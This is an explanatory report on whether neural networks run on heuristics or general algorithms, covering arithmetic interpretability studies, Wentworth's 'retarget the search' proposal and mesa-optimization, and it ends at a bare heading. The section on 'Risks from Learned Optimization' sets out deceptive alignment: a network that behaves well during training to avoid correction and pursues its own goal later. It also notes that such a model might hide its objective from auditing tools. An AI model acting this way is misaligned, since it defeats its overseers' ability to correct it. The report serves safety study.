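# Heuristics or General Algorithms: What a Neural Network's Inner Workings Mean for AI Safety

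## What it means for a network to run on heuristics or on a general algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from training. Engineers choose its layout, a stack of layers that each contain many small units called neurons. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well on many examples. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama is a neural network that takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network follows to get from a question to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these steps by examining the weights and the activations, which are the values that neurons take while the network handles a particular input.

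In this report, a *heuristic* is a simple learned rule that gives a useful output on a limited range of inputs, such as "if both numbers are close to 50, favor answers close to 100". A *heuristic ensemble*, or bag of heuristics, is a set of many overlapping heuristics that add together to produce the behavior of a network or part of one. For instance, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello seems to track the board with many rules that each concern a few squares. A *general algorithm* is one procedure that gives the right output across a whole class of inputs, including inputs never seen in training. One example is the column addition taught in school, which works even on pairs of numbers that nobody has added before.

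AI safety researchers pay special attention to *internal search*, which is computation inside a network that generates possible plans or outputs and selects among them by some criterion. Programmers build chess programs to do this by listing moves and scoring the results. A network might also learn to do it through training alone. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that runs internal search for options that score high on an objective represented inside it, called its *mesa-objective*. Suppose engineers train a network to find the exit of mazes in which the exit door is always green. The network might learn to compare routes and take whichever one ends at something green. Nobody could tell this objective from the intended one during training. But in a maze with a red exit door and a green armchair, the network would head for the armchair. Such a maze is an *out-of-distribution input*, an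 input of a kind that training did not cover.

Three more terms describe ways of examining a network. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activations, such as whether the text is in French. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so researchers also make *interventions*, deliberate changes to activations or weights, to see whether behavior changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with the activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". An *audit* examines a model for hidden or harmful tendencies.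 An auditing team might use probes and interventions alongside ordinary tests to find out whether a coding assistant writes weaker code for certain customers.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59 in columns, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Repeating these steps works for numbers of any length.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first worked out how in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues extended the analysis. Their method replaces part of the model with a more readable imitation, built from "features" that each respond to a recognizable pattern, and then traces which features influence which. On the prompt "36+59=" they found two parallel paths. On the path that estimates the sum, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" feeds a feature for "the sum is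 near 92". On the path that finds the exact last digit, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model combines the two results to get 95.

This works because numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five still singles out the right one. The estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the answer is 95. Neither path adds the two numbers, and no step in the account corresponds to carrying the 1. Yet when asked how it got its answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the textbook method, which the model had presumably learned to describe from its training text.

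The rule about 6 and 9 covers only a narrow fact about last digits, but the model uses it more widely than the word "heuristic" may suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. They also found it in journal citations, where the model predicted the year of volume 36 of *Polymer* by what amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Generalizing from such cases calls for some caution, because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried.

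### A network that learned a single procedure

A much smaller network provides a contrast. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

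From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers by the identities of school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

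This amounts to turning a dial by *a* and then by *b*. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so the wrap-around requires no separate step. For 70 + 60 and the candidate 17, for example, the difference is 113, which brings the dial back to its starting position.

A single dial barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five dials (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all five. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while deleting the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved performance.

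This is about as clean a general algorithm as anyone has found inside a trained network, but it applies to a tiny class of inputs. The network has one input slot for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot receive 113.

### The bag of heuristics and what later studies made of it

Researchers dispute whether anything so tidy forms inside language models, which train on general text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that it does not, and their study popularized the phrase "bag of heuristics". They tested four models, two of them from the Llama 3 family, on short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the performance. An automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of these neurons to a named type of heuristic. One neuron was active on subtractions whose result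 lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a certain remainder. The model answers 226 − 68 correctly because many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158.

Interventions supported the account. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. A partial drop is expected if several heuristics contribute to every answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than problems it got right, but those heuristics together gave the correct answer too little weight. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged that people had chosen the categories. They also noted that these models read a number of up to three digits as one token, and that a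 model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the research into an "algorithmic" and a "heuristic" camp. The best-known challenge from the algorithmic side is *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third. It found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 along a kind of helix that winds around a straight line with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line gives a number's size, and the loops give its remainder when divided by each period. To add, the models rotate along the loops, much as the modular-addition network turns its dials.

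Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely. When they replaced the real inputs to its most important neurons with values computed from the helix formula, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance. But they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, and they acknowledge that this method may be one of several. GPT-J also solved only 80.5 percent of the problems, so if it does run a general algorithm, it does so with a good deal of noise.

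The two studies disagree partly over how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results with a certain remainder is a heuristic in one study and a reading from one of the dials in the other. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, make a similar point about digits. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In the problem 347 + 231, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the second problem's answer, 773. Neurons that look like heuristics, such as one for results between 900 and 999, tended to belong to the matching digit group, so the rules may be fragments of a larger organization. The evidence for this link is a small sample examined by eye. The groups are also very large, with about 60 percent of the neurons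 per layer in Llama 3 8B, and swapping the units digit in addition worked only about half the time in that model.

This organization partly breaks down on longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so it has to determine the carry into each column before it has written the columns that produce the carry. Probes read the sum of the current column from the model's activations with 98.6 percent accuracy. The carry behaved more like a continuous estimate that the model rounds down, so that a value of 1.51 gives a carry of 1. When the true value was close to a whole number, slight noise could push the estimate across it, and the model's off-by-one errors clustered there. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave the correct digit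 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the true column sum and the probe's carry. The model appears to do column addition but estimate the carry instead of calculating it exactly.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations more directly, on a task outside pure arithmetic, in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. A general algorithm would convert both lengths to one unit and compare them, while a set of heuristics would weigh two cues, that 110 is the larger number and that the meter is the larger unit.

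Errors clustered near ties, which fits either account, since an imprecise conversion would also fail there. The model's preferences distinguish the two accounts better. For near-ties between metric lengths, the true difference in length explained 2 percent of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences, while two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76 percent. Sasaki and colleagues claim only that these cues fit better than the other candidates they tried.

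A model can still use the same heuristics across different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models on arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and found that each model used a small core of the same neurons for all three formats. Where a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. The high figure is less surprising given that the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the answer, but the result does count against the idea that each format has its own rules.

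These studies suggest that the models are more organized inside than the word "bag" implies. But none of the studies found a language model that carries digits exactly, as a schoolchild does.

### Why the two pictures are ends of a range

The modular-addition network is a less clear example of a general algorithm than it first appears. Later researchers found networks that solve the same task with a variant they named the "pizza", which averages two points on the circle, whereas the "clock" adds their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it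 must be 10. In the networks, each neuron is active on a set of numbers that includes the answer and many others, and the answer is the number the sets share.

Each neuron in the modular network gives only a partial hint, but together the neurons carry out an algorithm backed by a proof. The network differs from the 36 + 59 case mainly in how many inputs it handles correctly. Its hints overlap to single out the right answer for practically every pair, while those in a language model do so for most sums of moderate size.

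Some interpretability researchers propose the bolder hypothesis that neural networks are nothing but heuristics, with simple, readable functions in each layer feeding their outputs to further simple functions in the next. This broad version is hard to refute, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions. A desktop computer, for example, consists of logic gates that are each easy to understand, but nobody would try to understand a web browser by reading the gates. The hypothesis needs limits before it can predict anything, such as limits on how many earlier heuristics may feed a later one or how many jobs one heuristic may have. The evidence for it is also biased, because current tools find simple rules most easily.

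Most networks probably mix heuristics with general algorithms. A heuristic may trigger a search, as when a chess player recognizes a dangerous position and then starts to calculate. A search may also rely on heuristics, as when a chess program uses rough rules to discard most moves before examining the rest. A single model can also use different methods on different tasks, or two methods at once. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skips it. When the same model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line, and the chosen word shaped the line that led up to it. This is at least close to internal search, although the same model adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

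### Three questions and four views

Arguments about heuristics and algorithms often conflate how a model computes, whether people can read the computation, and whether the model is safe. Networks trained on modular multiplication show that a model can run a general algorithm that people fail to recognize. Earlier analyses found a dense spread of frequencies in these networks, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that result to the mathematical transform those analyses used. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents if each nonzero number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform suited to this structure reveals a few clean frequencies and a readable algorithm in the same networks.

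Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the opposite case. The model uses two heuristics that are easy to follow once someone has traced them, though its own explanation doesn't describe them. Whether a network is safe is a separate question from whether people can understand it. Engineers might understand exactly how the maze network searches for green things and still not want it to steer a vehicle, while a network that sorts photographs of leaves may be harmless even if its workings are too tangled to follow.

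The questions are still connected, but AI safety researchers disagree about how. Some would prefer to find a general algorithm inside a network, because people can check and correct one procedure more easily than thousands of special rules. Others see learned search as the main danger, because a system that searches can pursue a wrong objective very competently, and they consider heuristic ensembles safer. A third group argues that an ensemble can behave dangerously without any search and gives an auditor no single place to look. A fourth view is that a model's behavior in tests and the training that produced it matter more for safety than the kind of mechanism inside.

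## The view that a general algorithm is easier to check and correct

One argument for preferring a general algorithm is that it is easier to check. If an auditor finds that a network sorts numbers by a single compact method, the auditor can study that method once, work out the conditions under which it succeeds, and rely on it wherever those conditions hold. With a heuristic ensemble, the auditor would have to examine each rule and how the rules combine on every kind of input.

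The argument also applies to a network's goals. If a network plans by internal search, some part of it has to score the options, so an auditor can look for the objective that determines the scores. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expects even an objective with many separate cases to stay readable. If the objective is wrong, engineers might be able to replace it and keep the rest of the network.

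### A network that sorts and a program that sorts

In the essay *Search versus design* (2020), AI safety researcher Alex Flint explained why readable procedures deserve more trust. Flint imagines needing a program that sorts lists of whole numbers without knowing any sorting algorithms, and either writing one from scratch or training a neural network. Training looks attractive because it is clear what a sorted list is and easy to generate unlimited examples. But even if the trained network passed every test, Flint would not stake lives on it. Any set of tests contains a longest list and a largest number, and passing them is little evidence that the network can handle longer lists or larger numbers.

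The writer of a sorting program can explain why it works. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The numbers handled so far are in order after every step, so the whole list is in order at the end. This argument covers lists of any length, including lists that nobody has tested.

Flint thinks most engineering depends on explanations like this. A programmer can think of adding a row to a database table and ignore which bits change on the disk, because the simple explanation is accurate enough to prevent nasty surprises. Aviation regulators approve a new aircraft based partly on test flights and partly on the manufacturer's explanation of how each subsystem works. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well, but it produces no such explanation, and making the network's parts understandable to people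 doesn't improve its score.

To trust the sorting network, Flint would take it apart, write down what each piece does as a fragment of program code, and check whether the fragments together form a correct sorting method. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this with modular addition. Their trigonometric identities explain why the network's answers are right, which a list of correct answers could not do.

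Flint, however, doubted that explanations worked out after training would be accurate enough. He recommended automating design so that it produces a system and its explanation together. His essay therefore supports the value of a readable procedure more than the hope of finding one in an existing network.

Some readers of the essay thought the sorting example set too strict a standard. One said he or she would choose the network over a human sorter if it had passed several million tests and the inputs were not going to change, and added that nobody should build a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint accepted that the example was unrealistic, but replied that some conditions do have to hold at every step, such as never pushing the Earth's temperature outside the range that people can survive. The critic's choice also depends on the inputs staying the same, and an AI system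 in wide use will meet situations that its tests left out. In those situations, an explanation of how the system works is more useful than a record of past success.

Another reader pointed out that a formal proof can show that a program sorts correctly even if nobody understands the program. This works for sorting because mathematicians can state exactly what a sorted list is, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a helpful assistant. The same reader doubted that every task has a compact solution. Networks can turn a picture of a horse into one of a zebra, which probably requires knowing more about how the two animals look than a person could hold in mind. So an auditor could at best hope to find compact procedures in some parts of a large model.

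### Retargeting the search

Planning is the part where a compact procedure would help most with safety. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a way to exploit one in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), a post better known by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two assumptions:

- The model has an internal concept of something that people would want it to aim at. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction.
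- The model has developed a general-purpose internal search, one that can work toward many different goals depending on what it receives as its target.

If both hold, engineers would find the concept, find the search process, and connect the two, either by rewiring the network or by changing the input that sets the search's goal. In the maze network that learned to head for green things, they would look for the network's concept of an exit and the part that compares routes, then make that part favor routes that end at an exit. The network should then go past the green armchair.

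Wentworth expected the details to be messier. Engineers might have to build the target from several of the model's concepts. They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, while the search is only partly formed, so that a badly aimed model never becomes capable. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values".

The proposal would remove the *inner alignment* problem, which is getting a model to search by the objective its developers chose. It would leave *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing an objective that people would be happy to see a powerful system pursue. A maze robot with "reach the exit" as its objective no longer chases armchairs, but it may still knock people over on the way. Wentworth would not try the method in its current form on a superintelligence, because a system that good at pursuing its objective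 could cause a disaster if the objective were slightly wrong.

Removing the inner problem also depends on tools that a model cannot fool. A commenter on the post objected that a deceptive model would try to disguise its objective. Another suggested running the tools from the start of training, to catch the objective before the model can hide it.

### Whether the two assumptions hold

The assumption about concepts draws on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which says that many kinds of minds end up with roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same world. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth illustrates it with a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and an AI would all have reason to think in terms of these quantities.

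Human values may be a less natural concept than the energy of a gas. A reader of the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds are built, so they might not be natural concepts for an AI. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) raises the subtler worry that the model may have a concept of human values that is too fuzzy to serve as a target.

Current tools are also inadequate for retargeting. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth judges ROME, a technique that edits single facts in a language model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, too unreliable for this purpose because the parts of the network it edits usually carry several unrelated meanings. He thinks researchers keep assuming that a network stores concepts in neurons or directions, when they should discover what the units are. They would then still have to translate between the network's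 concepts and human ones. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still planned to retarget the search and still saw the theory of natural abstraction as the main bottleneck.

As for the second assumption, Wentworth explained in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), why he expected general-purpose search. He uses the term for any process that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can use itself to solve smaller parts of a problem. For example, to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A search with Seattle built in as the destination couldn't plan the first leg, so the search has to accept other pairs of cities. Wentworth also argues that training favors compact solutions, and that one reusable search is more compact than a separate method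 for every goal.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for internal search, found the follow-up partly persuasive. He replied that the advantage of self-calling search applies only to networks that can loop, which transformers do not do within a single pass. He also disputed the argument from compactness, writing that training typically favors small weights, which are not the same as a short program. If large models contained compact programs, engineers should be able to shrink them ten- or a hundredfold, but they managed only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought the two kinds of simplicity might be closely related.

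### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the main objection to retargeting in the discussion under Wentworth's original post. Comparing plans takes computation, so a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is in generating good candidates. If training has shaped those candidates to suit the old goal, giving the model a new way to choose among them may achieve little.

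Another commenter in the same discussion used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to illustrate the problem. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and this search would work for any aim, but the program is strong largely because it also has specialized knowledge about winning. The University of Vermont reproduces part of an older, hand-written version of the function that Stockfish used to judge positions. The function adds up scores for piece value, mobility, threats, king safety and other factors, and for most of these it subtracts the opponent's score from the player's own.

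The commenter imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximize the number of pawns it ever has. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so this goal is trivial if taken literally. Suppose instead that the aim is to have as many pawns as possible left after sixty moves. The old function is a poor guide to this aim. For instance, it rewards passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns blocking their way to the far side of the board, where they can become queens. But each promotion leaves the player with one fewer pawn. Chess programs can also consult endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. These tables record wins, draws and losses, so somebody would have to recompute them from scratch for the new aim.

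A retargeted Stockfish would still run, but it would play its new game far worse than a program built for that game. The commenter expected similar gaps in AI systems generally, and worried that developers who retarget their models would lose out to those who don't. Another participant replied that this matters only if competition is fierce. If developers could retarget all the most capable systems, systems that serve human values somewhat inefficiently might do well enough.

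### Shortcuts that come from the environment

Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. His example is a maze. The program A* (pronounced "A star") finds routes by keeping a list of partial routes and always extending the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go. To get the estimate, the program pretends that the maze has no walls. The shortest way to the exit is then a straight line, and its length follows from the coordinates of the current position and the exit:

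*h* = √((*x* − *x*ₑₓᵢₜ)² + (*y* − *y*ₑₓᵢₜ)²)

This estimate is a crude heuristic, since a wall may force a long detour. But if the exit moves, the program only has to put the new coordinates into the same formula. The real route is never shorter than the straight line, so the estimate is never too high, and computer scientists have proved that A* finds a shortest route under that condition. An auditor who knows this can trust the program for every exit in every maze of this kind, even though it relies on a heuristic.

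Wentworth uses the term problem relaxation for a general technique: ignoring some of a problem's constraints to get a rough guide to its solution. Someone with a crowded calendar can plan a shopping trip by first finding a free hour and choosing a shop later. The same approach works for planning a meeting or a workout, because the shortage of time has little to do with the particular activity. Wentworth expects capable models to learn many such shortcuts, along with general methods for inventing new ones.

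The disagreement depends on how a shortcut represents the goal. In the maze formula, the goal is a pair of numbers that anyone can change, whereas in Stockfish's evaluation it is built into every term. Training on a single goal does not favor keeping the goal separate, and Shah asked why a system that only ever searches for one thing would not develop many shortcuts for finding it. Training on many different tasks should favor shortcuts that take the goal as an input. Language models get a new task with nearly every request, so in this respect they are closer to the maze program than to Stockfish.

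But Shah also pointed out that if a search accepts any goal, another part of the model has to decide what to search for. If that part consists of heuristics, retargeting the search changes only a tool that the heuristics use. Wentworth replied that engineers should fix the target of only the outermost search, which sets all the smaller problems, and let it keep choosing subgoals freely. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. He still expected real systems to rely more on domain-specific knowledge and to use search in a minor role.

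Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human. Shah doubted it, even with full knowledge of the brain and the power to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on arbitrary jobs and figure out how to do them, although the result would be "something quite different from a human".

Even if retargeting proves impractical, finding the search could still be useful. One participant suggested that developers who can read a model's objective could restart training with changes, check the objective again, and repeat until the model learns the one they want. This would require much less of the tools, which would have to read an objective but not rewrite it.

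### An attempt on a small game-playing agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a direct test of Wentworth's idea. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned by trial and error to play Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The game therefore seemed a good setting for a planner that could aim at different goals.

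The first approach was to look for a goal in the agent's activations. Probes on the activations could predict which item the agent would gather or which achievement it would complete next, but probes given only the game screen and the agent's inventory did just as well. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals. This is not very strong evidence against an explicit goal. In Craftax the sensible next step is often obvious from the screen, so knowing a hidden goal would add little to the predictions.

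The second approach worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as for killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy. Agents that received the weights for two goals at once mostly pursued both.

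This looks like retargeting, but each new goal needed its own round of training to find the right weights. There was no single place where the researcher could write in any goal. According to the write-up, the agent has a set of reflexes tied to particular goals, which the transplant strengthens or weakens, and no long-range planning. That is closer to what Shah expected than to what Wentworth hoped for, at least in a small agent that had learned only one game. The write-up suggests that language models might be easier to retarget, since their training text covers almost any goal people might want to give them.

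### What an auditor should find

If the view is right, an auditor who examines the internals of a capable model should find the reusable search module that Wentworth describes, which takes an explicit objective as input. The model should use the same components to plan a journey as to plan a piece of software. A small part of the network should hold the current goal, and changing that part should redirect all of the model's behavior, even on inputs unlike those in training. The model should then pursue the new goal about as skillfully as the old one. If it becomes clumsy, as Stockfish does when it has to save its pawns, its skill was tied to the original goal.

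Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind and have located and edited plans in a few networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid toward a goal. The experimenters copied in activations from a version of the grid with the goal elsewhere and checked whether the model's next move changed. They used only cases in which the model moved optimally in both versions and the two versions shared no optimal move. Otherwise, a changed move might have reflected poor navigation instead of a new goal.

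An auditor also needs to know whether the goal is stored in one place. *Editing the Goal* (2026) examines this in π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The experimenters leave the instruction unchanged and edit the model's activations, first only at the word that names the goal, then also at the rest of the instruction, and finally at the camera images too. If the robot switches goals only after the wider edits, the model also stores the goal outside that word.

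If an auditor found no search algorithm in a model, the result would be hard to interpret. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that researchers have no clear idea of what a learned search would look like, and that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the textbook examples. An auditor who looks for something like A* could miss a planner that works differently. Finding a readable search module wouldn't be enough either, because the model might also make some of its decisions elsewhere. Before relying on the module, the auditor would have to show that nothing important bypasses it.

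## The view that learned search is the danger and heuristics are safer

Wentworth hopes to find a search process inside a network and redirect it. Other safety researchers would prefer that the network had no such process, because it might pursue the wrong objective very competently. They would rather find a heuristic ensemble, which may have no objective to pursue in secret.

### From search to deception

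In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" and much of the vocabulary that both sides still use. They count a system as an optimizer only if it runs internal search, no matter what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a working design was done by the person who designed it and not by the cap.

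They based the definition on internal structure because behavior in training doesn't show whether a network has an internal objective. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that a network with an internal objective and one with only heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and then behave very differently on new inputs.

Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for those that score well on the developers' objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *base objective*. If the resulting network also searches, it uses its mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote and which training kept only because it led to good scores. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue food, company and comfort, and that sometimes decide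 against having children.

A network is *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else, as with the maze network that learned to look for green things. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, but in a home with potted plants, the robot may vacuum up their soil. Another robot might have the objective of minimizing how much stuff exists, and clean only because it wrongly represents vacuuming up dirt as destroying it. That robot would stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still existed.

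"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that pseudo-alignment is likely to be common because many objectives fit the same training data, and because a rough proxy often takes less computation to pursue than the real objective. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply trying to avoid pain.

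The most serious case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with the wrong objective behaves well because bad behavior would lead training to change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

- The mesa-objective has to extend across updates to the weights, so that the network has something to gain later.
- The network has to represent the fact that training selects it for a certain objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
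- The network has to expect that the threat of modification will eventually go away.

They illustrate this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot will make five runs, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after that. If the robot goes to B on its first run, training gives it the objective of reaching A, and it gets to B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

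Further training may not correct such a network. Once it behaves well for strategic reasons, its mesa-objective has almost no effect on its outputs, so there is nothing for training to correct.

This reasoning assumes that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If so, a network could search without having a stable aim, and a network made entirely of heuristics could still consistently pursue an unsafe objective, so the absence of search would be little evidence of safety.

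### When training should produce search

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it gains nothing from search. Chess and Go have so many positions that the best programs of 2019 combined a hand-written search with learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce search when the environment is so varied that most situations are new. Heuristics have to work in every situation that may arise, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

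They make the argument more precise with a small mathematical model. It measures selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can supply *P* bits in total. It costs *f*(*x*) of these to produce a network that does *x* bits of search on its own, and training spreads the rest over *N* different situations. The total selection behind the network's behavior in any one situation is then

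(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and training should favor the value of *x* that makes this largest. Suppose, for example, that *P* is 1,000 and that each bit of internal search costs 50, so that *x* cannot exceed 20. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, while a network that relies entirely on search gets 20. With 100 situations, the network without search gets only 10 bits for each, and the searching network still gets 20.

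Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is rarely true. The more widely a heuristic applies, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule for adding 6 and 9, the less a network gains from search.

Like Wentworth, they also expect a preference for compact solutions to favor search. Memory for intermediate results makes search easier. A task that involves predicting people may do the same, because a network that models human planning could reuse the same machinery to plan. A penalty on computing time should favor heuristics, which give faster answers, but it could also make any search that does develop more likely to aim at a proxy that takes little computation. Developers might avoid search by training many narrow systems on restricted tasks instead of one general system.

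In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov put more weight on computing time. Programmers keep their programs short because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network, however, has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and any it uses to compare options can't go toward a better direct response. Vendrov therefore expected search mainly in tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. He thought AlphaStar, a network that plays the strategy game StarCraft, probably doesn't compare many options before it acts. The chess and Go program AlphaZero does examine tens of thousands of positions before a move, but its designers built that search in.

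Vendrov suggested that this could be good news for safety, but was unsure how much of the danger comes from search. Programs that look simple can be very hard to predict. For example, one rule halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and gets as high as 9,232. A network of heuristics may be harder to read than this rule and still fail in more predictable ways. Vendrov thought that an AI agent that learns all its behavior through training might be safer than an AI tool that writes C programs, because the programs would reflect programmers' preference for explicit search with a simple, brittle objective.

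### Why a network without a unified goal might have nothing to hide

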